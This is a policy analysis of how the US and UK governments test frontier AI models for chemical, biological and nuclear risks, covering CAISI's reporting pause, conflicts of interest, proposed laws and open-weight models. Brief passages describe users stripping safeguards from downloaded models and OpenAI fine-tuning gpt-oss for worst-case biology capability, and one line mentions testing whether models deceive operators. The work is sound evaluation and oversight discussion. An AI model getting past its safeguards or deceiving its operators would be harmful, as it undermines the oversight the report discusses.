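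About a week after President Trump signed the June 2026 order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's article, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The officials were worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISSI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

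NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes several that came out after the June instruction, among them reports on Chinese models. ABC News's report in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

One of these, CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), rates the openly published Chinese model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In its 17 July summary, NIST also warns that people who run an openly published model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

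Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report on another Chinese model. The two institutes tested only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, which were tested with their outer safeguards switched off. CAISI therefore still published some results for American models after the June instruction, though in this case as a group average.

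| Type of publication | What happened after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models' capabilities | Continued, with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 later |
| Findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship | Stopped, according to reports that Khanna cites |
| Reports on individual American models before release | None on NIST's list |
| Guidance on testing | Continued, including the draft on uplift in November |
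| Benchmarks | Scale AI published DualChem, made with CAISSI's advice, in October |

The findings on propaganda are the clearest loss. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cites reports that CAISI's latest evaluations omit this subject.

The June instruction stopped much less public reporting on American models, because NIST's list has only one older entry about a test before release, the joint evaluation with UK AISI. But the instruction makes new reports on American models unlikely, including any on chemical or biological risks.

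Every model assessment added to the list since June covers a Chinese model. This may be for practical reasons, since CAISI can download an open model and owes its developer no confidentiality. Even so, foreign readers may discount the findings of an American agency that reports in detail only on its country's competitors. UK AISI, by contrast, named an American model in its December paper on hacking.

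The administration has also been secretive about the terms of testing. In May the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, and Transformer reports that it gave no explanation. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office then refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

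Members of both parties have objected to the lack of publication. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 30 June, although ABC News dates Congress's questions from August. In the letter, which appears in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible". In a letter of 13 August, Khanna demanded, by 1 September, reasons for the directors' departures, the blocked reports and the removed web pages.

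Budd wrote mainly about competition and cybersecurity, and Khanna about propaganda, hacking and CAISI's leadership. Neither asked about weapons, so the administration could satisfy both without publishing anything about its tests of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

### Closer to the White House

In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISSI's leaders closer to where officials make decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

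ABC News reports that critics fear officials could alter or tone down findings on subjects including biological weapons to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from the summer, when the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, formally made the decision. CAISSI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISSI's tests had little influence. The results might have had more influence if technical staff had been closer to those advisers.

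Britain also offers some support for the view that closeness to a head of government is not by itself a sign of interference. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer considers these links one reason the British institute has more influence than CAISI.

People fear interference partly because of what the same officials have already done. Cairncross helped to impose the pause on reports, and his office later withheld the framework documents. Burns's removal suggests that the White House lets its opinion of a company affect how it runs the centre. If CAISI now reported that an Anthropic model was dangerous, or that a rival's was safe, some people would suspect a political motive even if the science was sound.

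No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding, but outsiders probably couldn't tell if someone had, because they rarely see results on American models. More standing would help CAISSI when the White House wants to act on a warning, but supervision could make it easier to suppress a warning that officials found inconvenient. The extra money had not arrived by early November, when the Associated Press still put the allocation at $10 million.

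### Testers that are also customers

The Energy Department provides the nuclear expertise for testing Claude and also has a large scientific partnership with Claude's developer, Anthropic. The multi-year partnership, which Anthropic announced under the Genesis Mission, covers energy, biology and scientific productivity. Anthropic hopes to supply the department's researchers with Claude and a team of engineers to build tools for them. When Anthropic describes its earlier work with the department, it mentions the nuclear classifier and the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the same sentence.

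OpenAI has similar ties through its partnership with the national laboratories, and it supplied ChatGPT for the Los Alamos study. It didn't pay for that study, and readers can judge the published data for themselves.

These ties could affect testing without anyone acting dishonestly. If a laboratory relied on a company's model for its research and wanted the company to send more engineers, for example, its managers might hesitate to push for a longer test or to dispute the company's account of a disappointing result. The people who test models for the NNSA may work entirely separately from the scientists who use Claude, but the public has no way to check.

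The government also has some power over developers as a customer. A department that can stop buying a product can ask for better access to it, and scientists who use a model every day learn how it behaves. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, to support evaluations when the government buys AI. A developer could lose sales after a poor result, which is more pressure than the voluntary testing agreements provide. It is unclear whether these evaluations will cover weapons risks.

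CAISI also depends on the companies for political support. OpenAI, whose models it tests, is one of its most prominent defenders and has publicly called for it to get more money and support. OpenAI may prefer a competent civilian tester to the alternatives. But because the centre has no permanent legal standing, it would find it hard to do without OpenAI's backing.

ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. The government also buys many cars, but that seems to do little harm to the crash tests, partly because anyone can see the results. Most results from testing AI models for nuclear risks have to stay secret, so commercial ties are a bigger problem at the NNSA and the weapons laboratories than they would be for a tester that could publish its work.

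### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a new organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is meant to defend against biological threats, not to test companies' models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the lab's first tasks as detecting new threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will work with Britain's public health, animal health and defence science agencies.

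The companies' share is almost entirely in kind. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, as well as "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will contribute research or tools, but the announcement doesn't include a value for their contributions.

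Credits are less useful than cash because the lab can't use them to pay salaries or buy access to a rival's model. They probably also cost the donors less than their face value, since the price of using a model normally includes some profit. The lab can use the public money for staff and equipment, so it could keep operating if a donor withdrew. It would be harder to replace research tools built around that donor's model, but having several suppliers reduces this risk.

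The government describes the lab as an independent non-profit and plans a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. It hasn't yet explained how it will choose the committee, or whether a company can withdraw its support at will. Those details matter more than the lab's legal status, because a non-profit can be independent of the government and still depend heavily on its donors.

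The lab doesn't decide whether a model is safe to release, so it doesn't have the direct conflict of interest that a paid tester would have. Its ordinary work could create an indirect one. Its scientists will use some of the most capable models on difficult biological problems, probably with fewer restrictions than the public, and could discover that one of them gives dangerous help with a pathogen. It is unclear from the announcement whether they could publish such a finding, or pass it to UK AISI, without the company's consent.

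Ministers also now have a reason to want good relations with two companies whose models UK AISI tests. There is no sign so far that this has made the institute more cautious. Five weeks after the announcement, it published its paper on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A serious biological finding about a donor's model would be a harder test of its independence.

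## Arguments over voluntary and compulsory testing

A government body in the United States or Britain can test an unreleased AI model for weapons risks only if the developer agrees. Some people think the testing works because it is voluntary. Others think voluntary testing is a useful start, but that Congress should require testing by law. A few critics think the partnerships between companies and government mostly help companies decide for themselves which risks count.

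### The case for keeping it voluntary

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary testing, and both Scale AI's work with CAISI and Anthropic's work with the NNSA depend on it. One argument for voluntary testing is speed. Agencies don't have to wait for Congress, which had passed no safety requirements for AI models as of August 2026, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. Companies can also act quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to the company's systems. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the promise, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

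Supporters also argue that voluntary testing preserves trust. Anthropic, for example, gave CAISI and UK AISI unprotected models and its records of known weaknesses. A company that feared a fine might hand over only what the law required.

Companies and governments need to trust each other because each has information the other lacks. An essay in TIME argues that companies do not have the classified intelligence to understand who threatens to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while governments lack data on suspicious users and do not fully understand the models. It calls for partnerships designed for national security.

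Politicians also make an economic argument. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The events of 2026 weaken the argument from trust. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline because of a weakness in their safeguards that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored access on 30 June. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, and thinks it left trust low. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint in August (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A law would bind the government as well as the companies, so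 it could make officials more predictable.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators, disclose the results and be accountable to the government. The company seems to regard voluntary work as a good way to develop tests, but not as a substitute for law.

### The case for triggers and duties

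Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wants governments to decide in advance which findings should lead to action. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president.

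Panjabi proposes three such triggers for AI and biology, each with a matching action:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgment. Independent evaluators should red-team models before release to look for this ability.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. Biological design tools should carry watermarks so that investigators can trace such sequences.
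- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of desktop synthesis machines should do more screening.

Panjabi reads the September accord between the White House and AI companies as covering biosecurity, but objects that it largely lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Anthropic had recently disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models, including one involving research on how H5N1 adapts to mammals. It banned the accounts, but nobody had decided beforehand what else should happen.

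The comparison with bird flu is helpful but imperfect, because sustained spread between people is a fairly clear event, while help from AI is a matter of degree. In the Active Site trial, beginners with AI did somewhat better at growing cells than those without it, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some people would say this result met Panjabi's first trigger, and others would say it fell far short. A usable trigger would need to specify a task, a numerical threshold and a minimum sample size. A government would also have to decide what to do with the model if the trigger were met.

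The Belfer Center report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues proposes legislation based on the same idea. Developers whose models crossed set thresholds of computing power and biological capability would have to test them for biological and chemical misuse before release, keep the results, and test again after major updates. Congress would authorise CAISI to define the thresholds, red-team models, review companies' internal governance and impose fines.

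The biological tests would check whether a model can produce usable protocols for making or altering a pathogen, help non-experts make up for tacit knowledge they lack, help make a biological agent more harmful, or help someone get around existing controls. Another team would have to be able to reproduce the results, which few published tests allow today.

Their main argument is that a company that pays for biosecurity bears a cost its careless competitors avoid, while the public gets most of the benefit. They would therefore combine the duties with tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits.

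The best objection to a duty to test is that it could grow into a licensing system. Lawfare reports that Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before release. The article treats this as overreach. Proving safety would be difficult for weapons risks, since even the Active Site trial left the effect of AI uncertain. But the Belfer Center proposal would require testing, which is much easier than proving safety.

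### The charge that companies define the risk

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a more basic objection. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that societies should decide democratically how much risk to accept, as they did for nuclear plants. They write that companies and allied safety organisations have taken over that decision for AI. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established safety methods with vague alternatives that allow weaker standards.

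Their paper is mainly about military uses of AI, but its argument also applies to CBRN testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each wrote their own definition of dangerous help. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds without needing anyone's permission. When a company mentions its work with a weapons agency, readers may assume the agency also approved the company's thresholds.

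If this objection is right, compulsory testing would not be enough, because a law could require tests and still let each company choose the pass mark. The critics propose holding AI to the standards that already govern safety-critical and defence systems.

That remedy is harder to apply to weapons than to reactors. Engineers can use years of records to estimate how often a pump fails, but there are hardly any records of AI-assisted attacks, and attackers change their methods when one fails. Governments have also shaped some of the companies' work. The NNSA wrote the risk indicators for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, and UK AISI found faults that the companies had missed.

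The objection is still persuasive about thresholds, because someone has to decide how much uplift is too much, and companies currently do. It is less persuasive as a reason to end partnerships. The TIME essay also criticizes current risk categories for focusing on the most apocalyptic threats and neglecting more probable ones, but it recommends closer cooperation to fix this.

### What it costs to stay out

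The published terms of the American agreements include no penalty for leaving. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the June 2026 order to create informal pressure instead. If most developers take part in a voluntary scheme, it can become the standard that customers and courts expect, and developers that stay out may damage their reputations.

The government has shown that it can seriously harm an AI company. According to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. The June takedown harmed the company again. But Anthropic had a testing agreement both times, and neither dispute was about refusing a test. Other developers could conclude that cooperation offers little protection, but also that refusing a test would anger the government further, so the effect on their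 behaviour is hard to predict.

A developer would lose less by quietly withholding a model from testers than by leaving a voluntary testing agreement. The published terms are loose enough that a developer could give testers very little and remain a partner, and outsiders would probably never find out.

### Rules that already bind developers

Several laws do impose duties, although the American ones deal mostly with disclosure.

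California's SB 53 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. They must publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Fines reach $1 million per violation. A developer that promises outside testing in its framework and then skips it could break the law. This gives some force to promises that used to be optional, although a developer could avoid the risk by promising less.

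New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say it covers "critical harm", which includes the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers must publish their safety protocols, including how they test for such harm. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, puts the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents at 72 hours and describes Illinois's SB 315 as a similar law.

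The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California prepared for such work in September 2026 by enacting SB 813 and AB 1405, which Lau and colleagues describe as creating state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors.

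The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to do adversarial testing, assess the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It lists CBRN attacks among the four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market and use independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out but must still comply with the Act.

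| Rule | CBRN duty | Role of outside testing | Does a government test count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers all four classes | Developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | They can report one, but don't need one |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish protections and test procedures for all four classes | No required outside test | They can report one, but don't need one |
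| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar framework and reporting duties | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Unlikely to replace the audit |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce CBRN risk, and report before release | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Plausibly, if the institute is independent and qualified |

A developer could meet the three state laws without showing a model to CAISI. A CAISI test alone wouldn't meet them either, because it measures a model, while the laws mostly govern a company's procedures. Of the four, only the EU lets a government body examine a model without the developer's consent. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, in serious cases, order its withdrawal. Those powers are mostly useful after release, and the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

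The state laws may not last, because in March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The proposal contained no safeguards for biological risk. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that one national standard could be better than differing state laws, but only if its rules on testing, transparency and incident reporting are at least as strong as California's and New York's. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would leave the United States with no compulsory AI safety rules.

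### The bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, the day the White House announced its voluntary accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would require safety reviews. He sought unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The objection prevented the bill from passing by unanimous consent, but the Senate did not vote it down.

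The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing compulsory. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a classified testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and supply their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

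For nuclear risks, the bill would again give a named department a deadline, as NSM-25 did before President Trump revoked it, but this time developers would have to take part. The bill doesn't mention CBRN weapons by name, but the programme would have to assess the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist organisation turns a model into a weapon.

However, the bill does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer complies by taking part and handing over what the department requests. Even if testers reported that a model gave serious help with a pathogen, the developer could still release it. The results would inform Congress, which would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

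Other proposals are less developed or less demanding:

- Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would have NIST set standards for advanced models, including open-source ones, with continuous testing by the government and third parties. It has no legislative text yet. An aide told Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that tests for biological and nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside groups could test whether models deceive their operators.
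- In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are promoting U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting".
- Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.
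- A bill by Senator Todd Young, which Cantwell co-sponsored, would give NIST's AI centre a basis in law but keep its testing standards voluntary.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Any law that passes soon will therefore probably be closer to Young's bill than to Hawley and Blumenthal's.

### Whether a duty would improve the tests

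A law could set the terms of access, guaranteeing testers a version of the model with reduced safeguards, a minimum number of weeks to test it, and no changes to it during the test. All three would make the results more informative, and current agreements don't publicly guarantee any of them.

A law that requires testing doesn't provide the people to do it, a point the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes about a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on how well CAISI could keep up with every major release. An overworked agency might also replace long expert sessions with a quick set of questions, making compulsory tests shallower than the voluntary ones.

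In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory vetting by comparing AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, but also warns that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year. UK AISI already seems to get roughly that much, and its testing is still voluntary. The British example suggests that more money would improve American tests sooner than compulsion would.

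Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want CAISI exempted from normal federal hiring rules so that it can recruit faster and negotiate individual salaries. Pay matters because a regulator would be competing for virologists and engineers with the companies it regulates.

Compulsory testing might also make companies more guarded, as supporters of voluntary testing fear. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by penalizing companies for refusing to take part but not for the faults that a test reveals. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill more or less does this, since it fines developers that don't participate or that release a model without participating. This approach gives the government only weak control over releases, but it is fairly good for getting honest information from companies.

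### Proposals for new institutions

Several authors think the bigger gap is in sharing intelligence. Hersman points out that government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about biological threats, whereas cybersecurity has had such channels for years. In War on the Rocks, she proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center in partnership with the leading companies. Its staff would combine intelligence with company data and run classified tests based on what real attackers are trying to do.

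Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest an AI Safety Fusion Cell inside CAISI, where specialists from Commerce, Energy, Defense, Health and the intelligence agencies would work together. As they describe it, the cell would include only government experts. It would probably improve tests, but it wouldn't by itself tell a company which threats to look for in its own traffic, whereas Hersman's centre could.

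*After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central point for information on AI risk. It also proposes that the Energy Department buy its own computing capacity and negotiate access to advanced models, so that government researchers could study them in secure buildings. Some users may object to an intelligence office receiving information drawn from their conversations, so the plan would need clear limits on what companies could pass on.

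*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes another new body, partly because AI could help weapons of mass destruction spread. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, had already called the existing arrangements insufficient because technical expertise is concentrated in a few companies.

A new centre would take time to build and would compete with CAISI for the same few specialists. Extending CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce seems quicker. But companies may share less confidential information with an agency that also punishes them, which is a good reason to keep Hersman's centre separate from any regulator.

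### Developers and models outside both systems

Voluntary partnerships cover only the developers that join them. Five companies have announced agreements with CAISI, but Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese developers have not. An American law could require Meta to take part. It could also bar a Chinese company from doing business in the United States, but it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. Lawfare stresses that publishing an open model may be irreversible.

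Monitoring has the same limit. Anthropic could find its five cases of biological misuse and ban the accounts because the conversations passed through its own systems. When someone downloads a model's weights and runs the model themselves, the developer can't see the conversations or ban the user, and it can't later add a classifier to that copy or repair a fault in it.

Refusals trained into an open model are also weak protection, because a user with enough skill and hardware can train them away. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff retrained a copy to be as capable in biology as they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that they judged even this version to fall short of the company's High level. This is the right kind of test for an open model, since it assumes that the safeguards will fail. The problem is growing,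 because OpenAI now rates its leading models High in biology and so couldn't use the same argument to publish them.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper co-written by UK AISI researchers, tested this by filtering hazardous biology out of the training text. The resulting models resisted long attempts to teach them the removed material and were no worse at unrelated tasks. But the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't already have the right documents.

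Specialised biological models are another gap. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review by Epoch AI of about 370 such models, in which fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications described any safeguards, though many of the models may be harmless. Universities and small laboratories build many of these models, few of which would reach the 10^26 threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The Belfer Center proposal would cover smaller models if they had dangerous biological abilities or had been trained on biological data.

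Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of AI and biological weapons, told Axios that open biological tools and data worry the team more than drug companies' proprietary ones. The study recommends nine measures, including limits on access to the most sensitive data and to the materials for a weapon, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). Guerra would let legitimate scientists keep their access through a tiered system, because closing the data to everyone would slow medical research.

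Controls on materials still work when testing rules don't cover the AI model. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop a dangerous one whether the customer used Claude, a downloaded Chinese model or a textbook. The United States does not require all suppliers to screen orders, and Panjabi notes that a bipartisan Senate bill to expand screening has not advanced since January.
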